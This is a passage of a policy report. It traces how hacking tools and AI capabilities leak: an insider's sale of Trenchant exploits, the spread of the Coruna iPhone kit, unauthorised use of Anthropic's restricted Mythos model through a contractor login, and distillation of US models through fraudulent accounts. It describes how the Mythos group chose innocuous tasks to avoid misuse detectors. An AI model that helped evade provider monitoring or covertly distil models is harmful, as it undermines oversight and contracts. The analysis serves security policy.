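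No rule like the one for intelligence staff appears to cover AI researchers. Those who leave a laboratory do not have to wait, report the new job or ask permission, unless they also held a designated intelligence position. An American who helps a foreign army build a targeting system for a listed weapon would need a licence for a defence service. Helping a foreign company train a general-purpose model normally would not count as a defence service, even if a foreign army later used the model.

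Trade-secret law forbids taking documents or code, and criminal law covers the theft of finished tools, as happened at the defence contractor Trenchant. Neither stops people from using their general skills in a new job. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, also refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

The closest precedent comes from the chip industry. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for Americans who support the production of advanced chips at certain plants in China, and some American engineers stopped work there. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write, because a chip plant has a known location and output, whereas one model can serve both a bank and an army. Many of the researchers are also not American, so a rule limited to citizens and permanent residents would not cover them once they went home.

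Raven suggests that a few such people can matter a great deal. DarkMatter lacked the expertise for the work in 2015, but within a year of hiring CyberPoint's managers it could break into iPhones. The managers were only part of the reason, because DarkMatter also had the Emirati state's money and CyberPoint's old workplace, and it could buy American exploits. A foreign AI developer would likewise need chips and data as well as experienced researchers, and the United States already restricts chip exports.

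## Trenchant: secret hacking tools sold by a defence contractor's manager

Peter Williams sold stolen exploits abroad, whereas the former CyberPoint staff in Project Raven took their skills abroad and bought exploits there. Williams rose to general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight of Trenchant's exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. Four months after he pleaded guilty, Google described Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that had reached Russian spies and Chinese criminals. Former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of it.

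### Trenchant and its manager

L3Harris created Trenchant in 2018 by buying and merging two firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had made the tool the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, and former Australian intelligence officers helped found Linchpin, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* on Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's site. Zetter's articles on the case draw on court documents.

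Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He joined one of the two firms in 2016, moved to Trenchant's Washington offices in 2023 and became general manager in October 2024. Trenchant's customers were the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These governments had far more influence over Trenchant than any of them had over a foreign spyware vendor, because they were its market.

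### The contracts with Operation Zero

In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, had brokered exploits since 2021, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer and says it sells only to buyers outside NATO. According to the Treasury, Operation Zero has also looked for ways to extract personal data that people enter into AI applications.

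Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the deals using court records. Williams signed a separate contract for each tool, the first for about $240,000. The broker would make an initial payment after confirming that the code worked, and pay more if it kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Like NSO's customers, the broker was paying for support as well as software, so Williams was selling his expertise along with his employer's files.

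The contracts promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and afterwards sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

### Why the controls did not stop him

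An FBI official, quoted in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, called Trenchant a "cleared defense contractor", meaning the government had approved it to handle classified work. Trenchant kept its most sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, and had systems to detect theft from it. These measures protect well against a hacker in another country, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on the network. He copied the tools to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the buyer.

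The first warning came in October 2024, when the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company started an internal inquiry, and Williams, who had recently been promoted, supervised the person in charge of it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

In February 2025 Trenchant suspended a developer in London, and Williams gave him the news on a video call. The company later fired the developer. Colleagues told him he was suspected of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, but he told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the company blamed a subordinate for what Williams had done. The court papers do not establish that he set out to frame anyone.

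The FBI had begun its own investigation in November 2024. In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, and delivered the code days before FBI agents interviewed him on 2 July. In the interview he described the easiest way an insider could have taken the code, and he later admitted that he had used this method. On 6 August the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

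Most of Trenchant's controls therefore relied on the honesty of the person at the top. An inquiry that reported to someone outside Trenchant's management, or a rule that two people must approve any copying, would have been harder for Williams to get round. The same safeguards would help an AI developer protect its model weights, which a trusted administrator can also copy to a drive. Export licensing did not stop Williams because he never applied for a licence. High pay did not stop him either, although he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts.

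### The sentence and the sanctions

On 24 February 2026 Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington, sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He had pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, whereas the charges in the Raven case rested on arms-export and hacking law. The trade-secrets charges did not require prosecutors to prove that the tools were classified or on the arms list. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were "commercial products", neither secret nor legally reserved for governments, and that Trenchant could sell them to anyone without official permission. The lawyer also said that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the Russian state would get them.

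The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, which Williams admitted. That figure seems to come from his own estimate, in an FBI interview, of what two of the eight tools were worth. In May the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported. The companies' evidence of their losses is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual loss. Neither figure measures the harm to people whom later users of the tools may have hacked.

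On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury froze any American assets of Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies, including a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals. The State Department imposed further sanctions on Zelenyuk and two of his companies. These were the first sanctions under a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

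The measures may do little to hinder the broker's trade. It paid Williams in cryptocurrency and looks for customers outside NATO. Zelenyuk had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, partly to get round earlier sanctions on Russian banks, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Operation Zero had already sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the Treasury, which did not name the user.

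### Coruna's three known users

Coruna is a hacking kit of 23 exploits arranged in five chains. Each chain can take over an iPhone in stages after its owner opens a web page. The kit works on Apple software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use by three different groups in 2025.

In February, Google's researchers caught parts of it in an attack by a customer of a surveillance company. They named neither the customer nor the company. TechCrunch, as quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC), described the customer as a government, but Google's researchers described the operations only as highly targeted.

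In the summer the same code turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, which served it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes these attacks to a group that it suspects of spying for Russia. By the end of the year the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese finance websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone in any location. Google attributes that campaign to criminals operating from China.

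The program that the criminals installed on victims' phones looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Google noted that some of the comments in its code read as though a language model had written them. The criminals mistakenly left a debug version, a developer's copy with the internal names still readable, on one site, which let Google recover the whole kit and learn what its makers had probably called it.

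According to Frielingsdorf in *Coruna*, the mobile security company iVerify analysed the kit separately and reached matching conclusions, so it is well established that the same code was present in all three campaigns. The order of the handovers is less certain, because Google knows when it first saw each group but not when each group got the kit. The Chinese criminals may have bought it from the Russians, from the Russians' supplier or from someone else.

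### Did Trenchant build it, and did Williams leak it?

The claim that Trenchant made Coruna rests mainly on two former L3Harris employees who spoke anonymously to TechCrunch. They said the unit had developed the kit at least in part, and one said Coruna was "definitely an internal name of a component", as quoted in TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*. Google had published the name about a week earlier, so the employee's recognising it is weaker evidence than if they had given the name before it was public.

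Technical evidence also supports this, though it doesn't identify the company. The developers wrote their notes in native English. Rocky Cole of iVerify told WIRED that the kit resembled other code publicly attributed to the US government and was "very likely" one of its tools, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

Coruna may also be connected to Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that the campaign also used, but separate teams can exploit the same flaw, so this does not prove a common author. Franceschi-Bicchierai, the TechCrunch reporter, wrote that Coruna itself had been used in the campaign, citing a single source. Trenchant probably built some of Coruna, though neither the company's records nor a court has confirmed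 it.

That Williams's thefts caused the leak is an inference, and the evidence for it is circumstantial:

- The dates fit. Williams signed a $2 million contract on 4 December 2023, the month in which Apple released the last version of its software that Coruna can attack. The FBI found a foreign broker with Trenchant code in October 2024, four months before Google first saw the kit.
- The price suggests a phone exploit. According to the court papers, the $2 million matched a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised that September, when it raised its prices for mobile phone exploits.
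- The buyer fits. Operation Zero offers its wares to the Russian government, and suspected Russian spies were the second group to use Coruna.

Other facts weaken the connection. Prosecutors have never said what the eight tools did, and the court papers call them only Items 1 to 8. Eight components would not make up a kit of 23 exploits unless some were bundles, which Trenchant also sold. The first user Google saw was a surveillance vendor's customer, and if that vendor was Trenchant, the customer may have been entitled to the kit. A legitimate user could also have lost it, or someone could have captured it during an attack, as Google did. Google wrote that "How this proliferation occurred is unclear", and suggested an active second-hand market in exploits. Williams's sales are a plausible explanation, but the public evidence does not rule out the others.

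### Mass use in 2026

Apple fixed the newest browser flaw that Coruna uses to break in in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. By the time Google saw it, the kit was of little use against a target who kept their phone up to date. Thieves can still make money from old exploits, because they do not need to infect any particular person and many visitors to a website have not updated. This may be why the kit came onto a second-hand market. The Hacker News (2026) reported that iVerify called the criminals' campaign the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

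A second kit, DarkSword, spread faster than Coruna. It attacks newer software, and none of the evidence about Trenchant concerns it. Google has seen several groups using it since November 2025, including customers of a Turkish surveillance vendor and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. Ukraine's government reported that attackers had placed it on hacked news and government websites (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*). Researchers disclosed DarkSword in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, where any criminal could copy it (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*).

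Both kits then reached the general public through advertising. In *MoldyRoost*, a study for the advertising security company Confiant, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between 12 May and 17 November 2026. Its adverts targeted people in over 47 countries. Anyone who tapped one on a vulnerable iPhone could lose passwords, messages, photos and cryptocurrency without downloading anything.

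The operators distributed Coruna and DarkSword but did not write them. They bought adverts in bulk, hid the pages behind them from inspection, and sent each phone the kit that suited its software. In November one of their servers exposed its source code, which showed that the system credited every stolen wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim. The code also referred to two more kits, SilkPath and GhostWave, for phones that the first two could not attack. Some of the files for these were missing, so it is unclear how well they work.

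Confiant's figures count domains and target countries, not infected phones. A separate operation called DeadTag re-registered more than 660 expired web domains that thousands of sites still loaded code from. It sold the traffic to other groups, one of which used it to spread both kits. The affected sites together had about 135 million visits a month, but the researchers did not report the number of infections. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reports that criminal attacks account for most of iVerify's detections. These come only from phones with iVerify's software, and state spies may be better at avoiding detection.

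### From exclusive tool to mass crime

The table separates what investigators saw or Williams admitted from what rests on anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Trenchant builds at least part of Coruna for allied governments | Two former employees, speaking to TechCrunch |
| April 2022 | Williams agrees his first sale to Operation Zero | Court records and guilty plea |
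| December 2023 | Williams signs the $2 million contract | Court records |
| January 2024 | Apple fixes Coruna's newest browser flaw | Google |
| October 2024 | The FBI warns Trenchant that a foreign broker has its code | Court records |
| February 2025 | A surveillance vendor's customer uses Coruna | Google's capture of the code |
| Summer 2025 | Coruna attacks selected Ukrainians | Google's capture, with Russian spies suspected |
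| End of 2025 | Criminals in China use Coruna on fake finance sites | Google's capture of the whole kit |
| March 2026 | Google and iVerify publish their findings, and DarkSword appears on GitHub | Public record |
| May to November 2026 | Adverts carry both kits to more than 47 countries | Confiant |

Coruna went from highly targeted operations to indiscriminate theft in about ten months, counting from Google's first sighting. The change probably took longer, since the kit must have existed before Google caught it. If Williams's $2 million sale was part of the kit's spread, it took about two years. DarkSword was on a public website only about four months after Google first saw it, and adverts were spreading it within months of that. Two kits are too few to prove a trend, but public code clearly removes the step that slows criminals most, which is finding a seller.

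Apple's updates have done more to limit the damage than the prosecution or the sanctions. They also work against copies that nobody can trace, but only if owners install them. On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp said it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of Apple's software to update over the coming weeks, and would log out users whose phones showed signs of an attack (The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026)). Telegram had sent its users a similar warning days earlier. Neither company named the kits behind the attacks, and the news site inferred the link to Coruna and DarkSword.

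## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted AI model reached through a contractor

Peter Williams sold exploits that Trenchant's specialists had written by hand. By April 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could also find software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic, the American company that trained it, gave it only to chosen organisations, but a small online group was using it on the day Anthropic announced it, with help from a member who worked for one of the company's contractors.

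### Why Anthropic limited the release

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity comes from its broader skill with code. A model that can understand and change complex software can find and repair flaws, but it can also write exploits for them. Anthropic said the model had already identified thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

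Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. It published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and tests, but announced no plans to put the model on general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published a model card without putting the model on sale.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which sells competing models, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* noted that older models could find many of the same flaws, but more slowly. Speed matters, though, because a faster attacker can exploit more flaws before anyone fixes them. The best public evidence for Anthropic's claim came from Mozilla, which used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in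 its Firefox browser.

### How the restricted release worked

The release, called Project Glasswing, had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

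All the partners had hosted access, through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic could monitor their use of the model. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model card, explains that automated detectors looked for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. Blocking would have made the model less useful to them, because defenders testing a system make much the same requests as attackers.

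This arrangement depended on Anthropic's choice of customers, but staff at some of Anthropic's contractors also had access to its systems for their work.

### The unauthorised access

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

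To get in, the group needed credentials and the model's location. One member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, already had credentials, and the group worked out the location partly from information leaked from Mercor, a training-data company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* separates the two, an important distinction because the Mercor leak alone gave nobody a login.

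Anthropic said it was looking into a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond that environment. Anthropic did not name the vendor in its statement. Tom's Hardware wrote that the breach might also have exposed other Anthropic models.

The group reportedly used Mythos for simple jobs such as building websites, and not for hacking. Tom's Hardware says the members chose harmless tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. This account comes from Bloomberg's source, and only Anthropic, which runs the service, can check it against records of what the group asked. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group still had access. Neither that article nor Tom's Hardware says when Anthropic ended the access, and neither mentions stolen weights.

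### How well the restriction held

Without the weights, the group could use Mythos only while its login worked. But if it had asked Mythos for exploits, it could have kept them after Anthropic closed the account.

The group's choice of tasks also shows a limit of monitoring. A detector that looks for hacking will not flag an unauthorised person who asks for a website through a valid login. Catching that person requires checking who is using the account and whether their work calls for that model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned about the group from journalists, as NSO says it learns about abuse of Pegasus.

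David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. His reasoning is sound in general, but it does not fit this case, in which access reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A company that counts only its customers will underestimate how many people can reach a restricted model.

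Lindner also concluded that if an online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so, but he gave no evidence. Still, a foreign intelligence service could offer a contractor's employee far more than a forum could. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Tom's Hardware says where the group's members lived, so their reports don't establish whether the access crossed a border. The case shows a weakness that a foreign government could exploit, but not a transfer to one.

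### What training-data companies know

Mercor, the source of the leaked information, supplies several competing laboratories. Founded in 2023, it recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to produce material for training AI models, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. These experts solve problems, write example answers and judge an AI system's answers. The laboratory then uses their work to train the system's next version.

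The laboratory outsources the work to Mercor, which hires the experts. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91 percent came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on.

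A laboratory has to explain what it wants when it orders such data. A request for 5,000 difficult tax problems, with marking instructions, shows that the laboratory thinks its model is weak at tax and how it plans to improve it. ARI (2025), an American policy group, concluded that data companies can learn a great deal about the models their customers are developing and the abilities those customers are trying to improve.

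More of this work now involves reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting program, where a model practises tasks and software scores the results. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs these environments, in July 2026. Environments may need fewer human graders, in which case fewer people would see a laboratory's plans. But they also turn those plans into software, which is easier to copy than an expert's judgement.

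### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers added malicious code to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many developers use to connect their programs to AI models. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but Mercor was among the companies affected. Tom's Hardware attributes the tampering to a group called TeamPCP and the theft of Mercor's data to another group, Lapsus$, which allegedly took about four terabytes.

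Mercor confirmed the breach but not its full extent. The clearest harm was to its workers. The OECD incident monitor entry *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that their biometric data and screenshots of their computers were exposed, and that there were at least seven class actions by late April. One of these covers more than 40,000 people.

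The laboratories worried more about their methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the attack might have exposed how leading models are trained, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. No one has publicly confirmed that a competitor obtained this information. The Mythos case does show that the leak included useful information about Anthropic that Mercor had held and Anthropic could not protect.

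A shared supplier can also spread one laboratory's methods without any hacking, because employees who change jobs may take documents with them. In September 2025 Scale AI, a larger data company that competes with Mercor, sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential files, some about its plans for a major customer, and passed them to Mercor, his new employer, as Axios reported in *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

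Suppliers also sell the same product more than once. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, an environment sold to a single buyer costs four to five times as much as one that the supplier may sell to others. A laboratory can pay to keep an environment from its competitors, but the supplier's staff still have the skill they gained in building it, which laboratories find hardest to replace. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people in the business and found that experts are fairly easy to recruit, while managing them and checking their work is hard.

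### Suppliers with American and Chinese customers

Several data companies work for both American and Chinese laboratories. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names four suppliers that also serve American laboratories and the Pentagon. The Australian company Appen also increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo of The Information.

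| American supplier | Reported business with Chinese laboratories | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Confirmed Chinese clients in December, at under 1 percent of revenue |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Does not disclose customers |
| Surge AI | Chief executive travelled to China to meet laboratory executives | Does not disclose customers |
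| Turing | Named as a supplier, with no amount | Did not answer the New York Post |

The two Mercor figures may cover different periods. Either way, the sums are small for Mercor, since 2 percent of one quarter's revenue was at most about $12 million. But Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

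The estimate of $500 million is less solid. Two data entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the estimate covers a broad category of data work and that nobody has published a separate figure for environments. It also seems to conflict with researcher Nathan Lambert's *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), which found that Chinese laboratories prefer to build their reinforcement learning data themselves. But Lambert visited Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and several others, but not Tencent or ByteDance, so both accounts could be right about different companies.

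The trade is open and appears to be legal, since Roko's Basilisk found no current rule against selling training data to China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the New York Post that suppliers should have to choose between Chinese military-linked customers and American government contracts. That would put pressure on firms with Pentagon work but leave others free to sell.

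It is harder to establish whether Chinese customers also get American laboratories' methods. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor's Chinese sales in December, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian report on a Forbes story. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both critics would gain if Mercor lost customers, and the public evidence supports only the claim that Mercor sells data to Chinese companies.

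Even so, a supplier can pass on what it has learned without handing over a customer's files. Staff who have spent two years finding out what kind of problem improves an American model can write better problems for a Chinese one. The Americans in Project Raven had to move to the Emirates to pass on their skills, but a data company can do it from San Francisco and send the finished product abroad. Passing on skills this way requires no contact with the American model, unlike distillation through mass querying.

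### What the laboratories changed

Meta reacted most strongly to the Mercor breach. It paused its work with the company indefinitely in April and had not resumed by July. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, and TechRepublic reported that other large laboratories were reconsidering their work with Mercor.

The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was in talks to double its valuation. Lawfare's explanation is that laboratories find it too costly to leave suppliers that know how to produce good data, because bad data can ruin a training run. Yet Mercor gets nine-tenths of its revenue from a few laboratories, so they could stay and still demand outside security audits, separate storage for each client or the deletion of old project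 files.

AI laboratories can share suppliers of security tests as well as training data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported in August that incidents at the three companies involved the same supplier of security tests. A laboratory that checks its own systems carefully may still be exposed through a supplier it shares with competitors.

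After the Mythos incident, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the preview, roughly quadrupling the number of partners, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It then developed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which a US export order covered in June. Expanding Glasswing gets more software repaired, which was its purpose, but it also increases the number of logins that someone could misuse. Given the reported route, an easier safeguard than shortening the partner list may be to keep unreleased models out of reach of contractors' accounts unless a named person needs them for a task.

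## Subsidiaries, resellers and rented data centres: Chinese firms' access to American AI

Chinese AI companies buy training data openly from American suppliers such as Mercor. They also use American models and chips, which the American government tries harder to keep from them. They often get access through companies and data centres outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can open an account with an American laboratory, and a data centre operator in Malaysia can buy American chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. Until November 2026 neither practice normally broke American law.

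### Models sold to subsidiaries in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed the sales, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). It is less clear how much the subsidiaries bought, or whether their parent companies in China used the same accounts.

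All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The list, often called a blacklist, mainly limits what the Pentagon itself may buy, and American companies may still sell to the firms on it. Export controls restrict sales to particular organisations and places, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains, and Singapore was not a restricted place.

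The sales were also lawful under a long-standing BIS position that applies to most software used over the internet. BIS holds that a company does not export a program by running it on an American server and letting foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A hosted model fits the description because the customer receives answers while the weights stay on the server. The government departed from this approach in June 2026, when it restricted access to some of Anthropic's newest models.

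Like spyware firms such as Intellexa, the Chinese groups gained from having companies in several countries, though they used their foreign companies to buy rather than to sell. The Singapore subsidiaries also had less to hide, since OpenAI's policy allows some Chinese-owned customers.

### How the three laboratories treat Chinese-owned customers

Because no law covers this access, each of the three American laboratories has written its own rule. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, describes all three rules.

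OpenAI does not offer its models directly in China. It accepts companies with Chinese owners or managers in countries where it can monitor whether they follow its rules, and says a company's origin is not the only factor in its decisions. Google offers its AI products in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid customers to use the models' answers to train competing ones. It concedes that restricting access by location is not enough, because customers can easily get round it. A company in Hong Kong can use Google's models but needs a licence to import the most advanced chips, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

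Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies or their foreign offices. Since September 2025, its terms have excluded any company more than half owned by owners in China or another country it does not serve, wherever the company operates. Anthropic admits that this is hard to enforce, and in early July 2026 it began closing routes that customers had used to get around the ban.

OpenAI's approach gives customers less reason to use false names, because they can buy openly, so the laboratory knows whose requests to monitor. The argument for Anthropic's approach is that customers can copy a model's abilities through ordinary use, and monitoring may detect this only after they have saved the answers. Experience so far does not favour either approach, because both companies say that users linked to Alibaba have copied their models.

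### How distillation works

The copying method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights in small steps so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt.

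Companies first used distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A company that owns the teacher can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible output and can train the student to match them all. If p_T(y|x) is the teacher's probability of output y for prompt x, and p_S(y|x) is the student's, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ p_T(y|x) · log p_S(y|x), summed over all outputs y

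An outside customer usually sees only the teacher's answer, y*, so only one term of the training loss remains, −log p_S(y*|x). The customer learns less from each prompt and needs more of them. Outsiders can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, then train the student to give answers that score higher.

Distillation passes on some of the teacher's skills but not its weights or its developer's training methods. The student must already be a fairly capable model, and its developer needs chips to train it. The choice of prompts also matters, since easy questions bring out little that the student cannot already do. Data companies such as Mercor sell the kind of difficult, well-chosen tasks distillers need.

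AI companies routinely distil their own models, and no law forbids the technique. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. A customer who opens accounts under false names to do it also deceives the company.

### The accusations against Alibaba and other Chinese companies

Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which had nearly 29 million exchanges with the models, or about 1,160 per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little of the traffic. To find such a campaign, a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are linked, for example by shared payment details or similar prompts.

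Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, because Anthropic holds the records, and the two companies compete. The accusation has some support from OpenAI, which, according to InternetUA, cut off users linked to Alibaba in June 2026 on suspicion of distillation and informed the US government. OpenAI also competes with Alibaba, but it and Anthropic have different rules for Chinese customers and reached similar conclusions about the same group.

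On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts and broken contracts.

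Reuters also found disagreement over how much distillation has helped China. An American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers said it was only one of several causes. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has a reason to prefer its account, since the American one supports tighter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

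The alleged Alibaba campaign involved 29 million exchanges. If each produced 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, the total would be 29 billion. DeepSeek reported training the base version of its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not have given a model its general knowledge. But developers use far fewer examples in the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve hard problems, and 29 million good ones would be a very large supply. This suggests that distillation mostly speeds up companies that can already build strong models. But the calculation covers only one alleged campaign, and a company may run several.

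### Renting chips that never enter China

A company needs a great deal of compute to train a student model, and more to run it for customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies can avoid the restriction by renting chips in another country. Their engineers send data and code to a data centre there over the internet, train a model and download the result.

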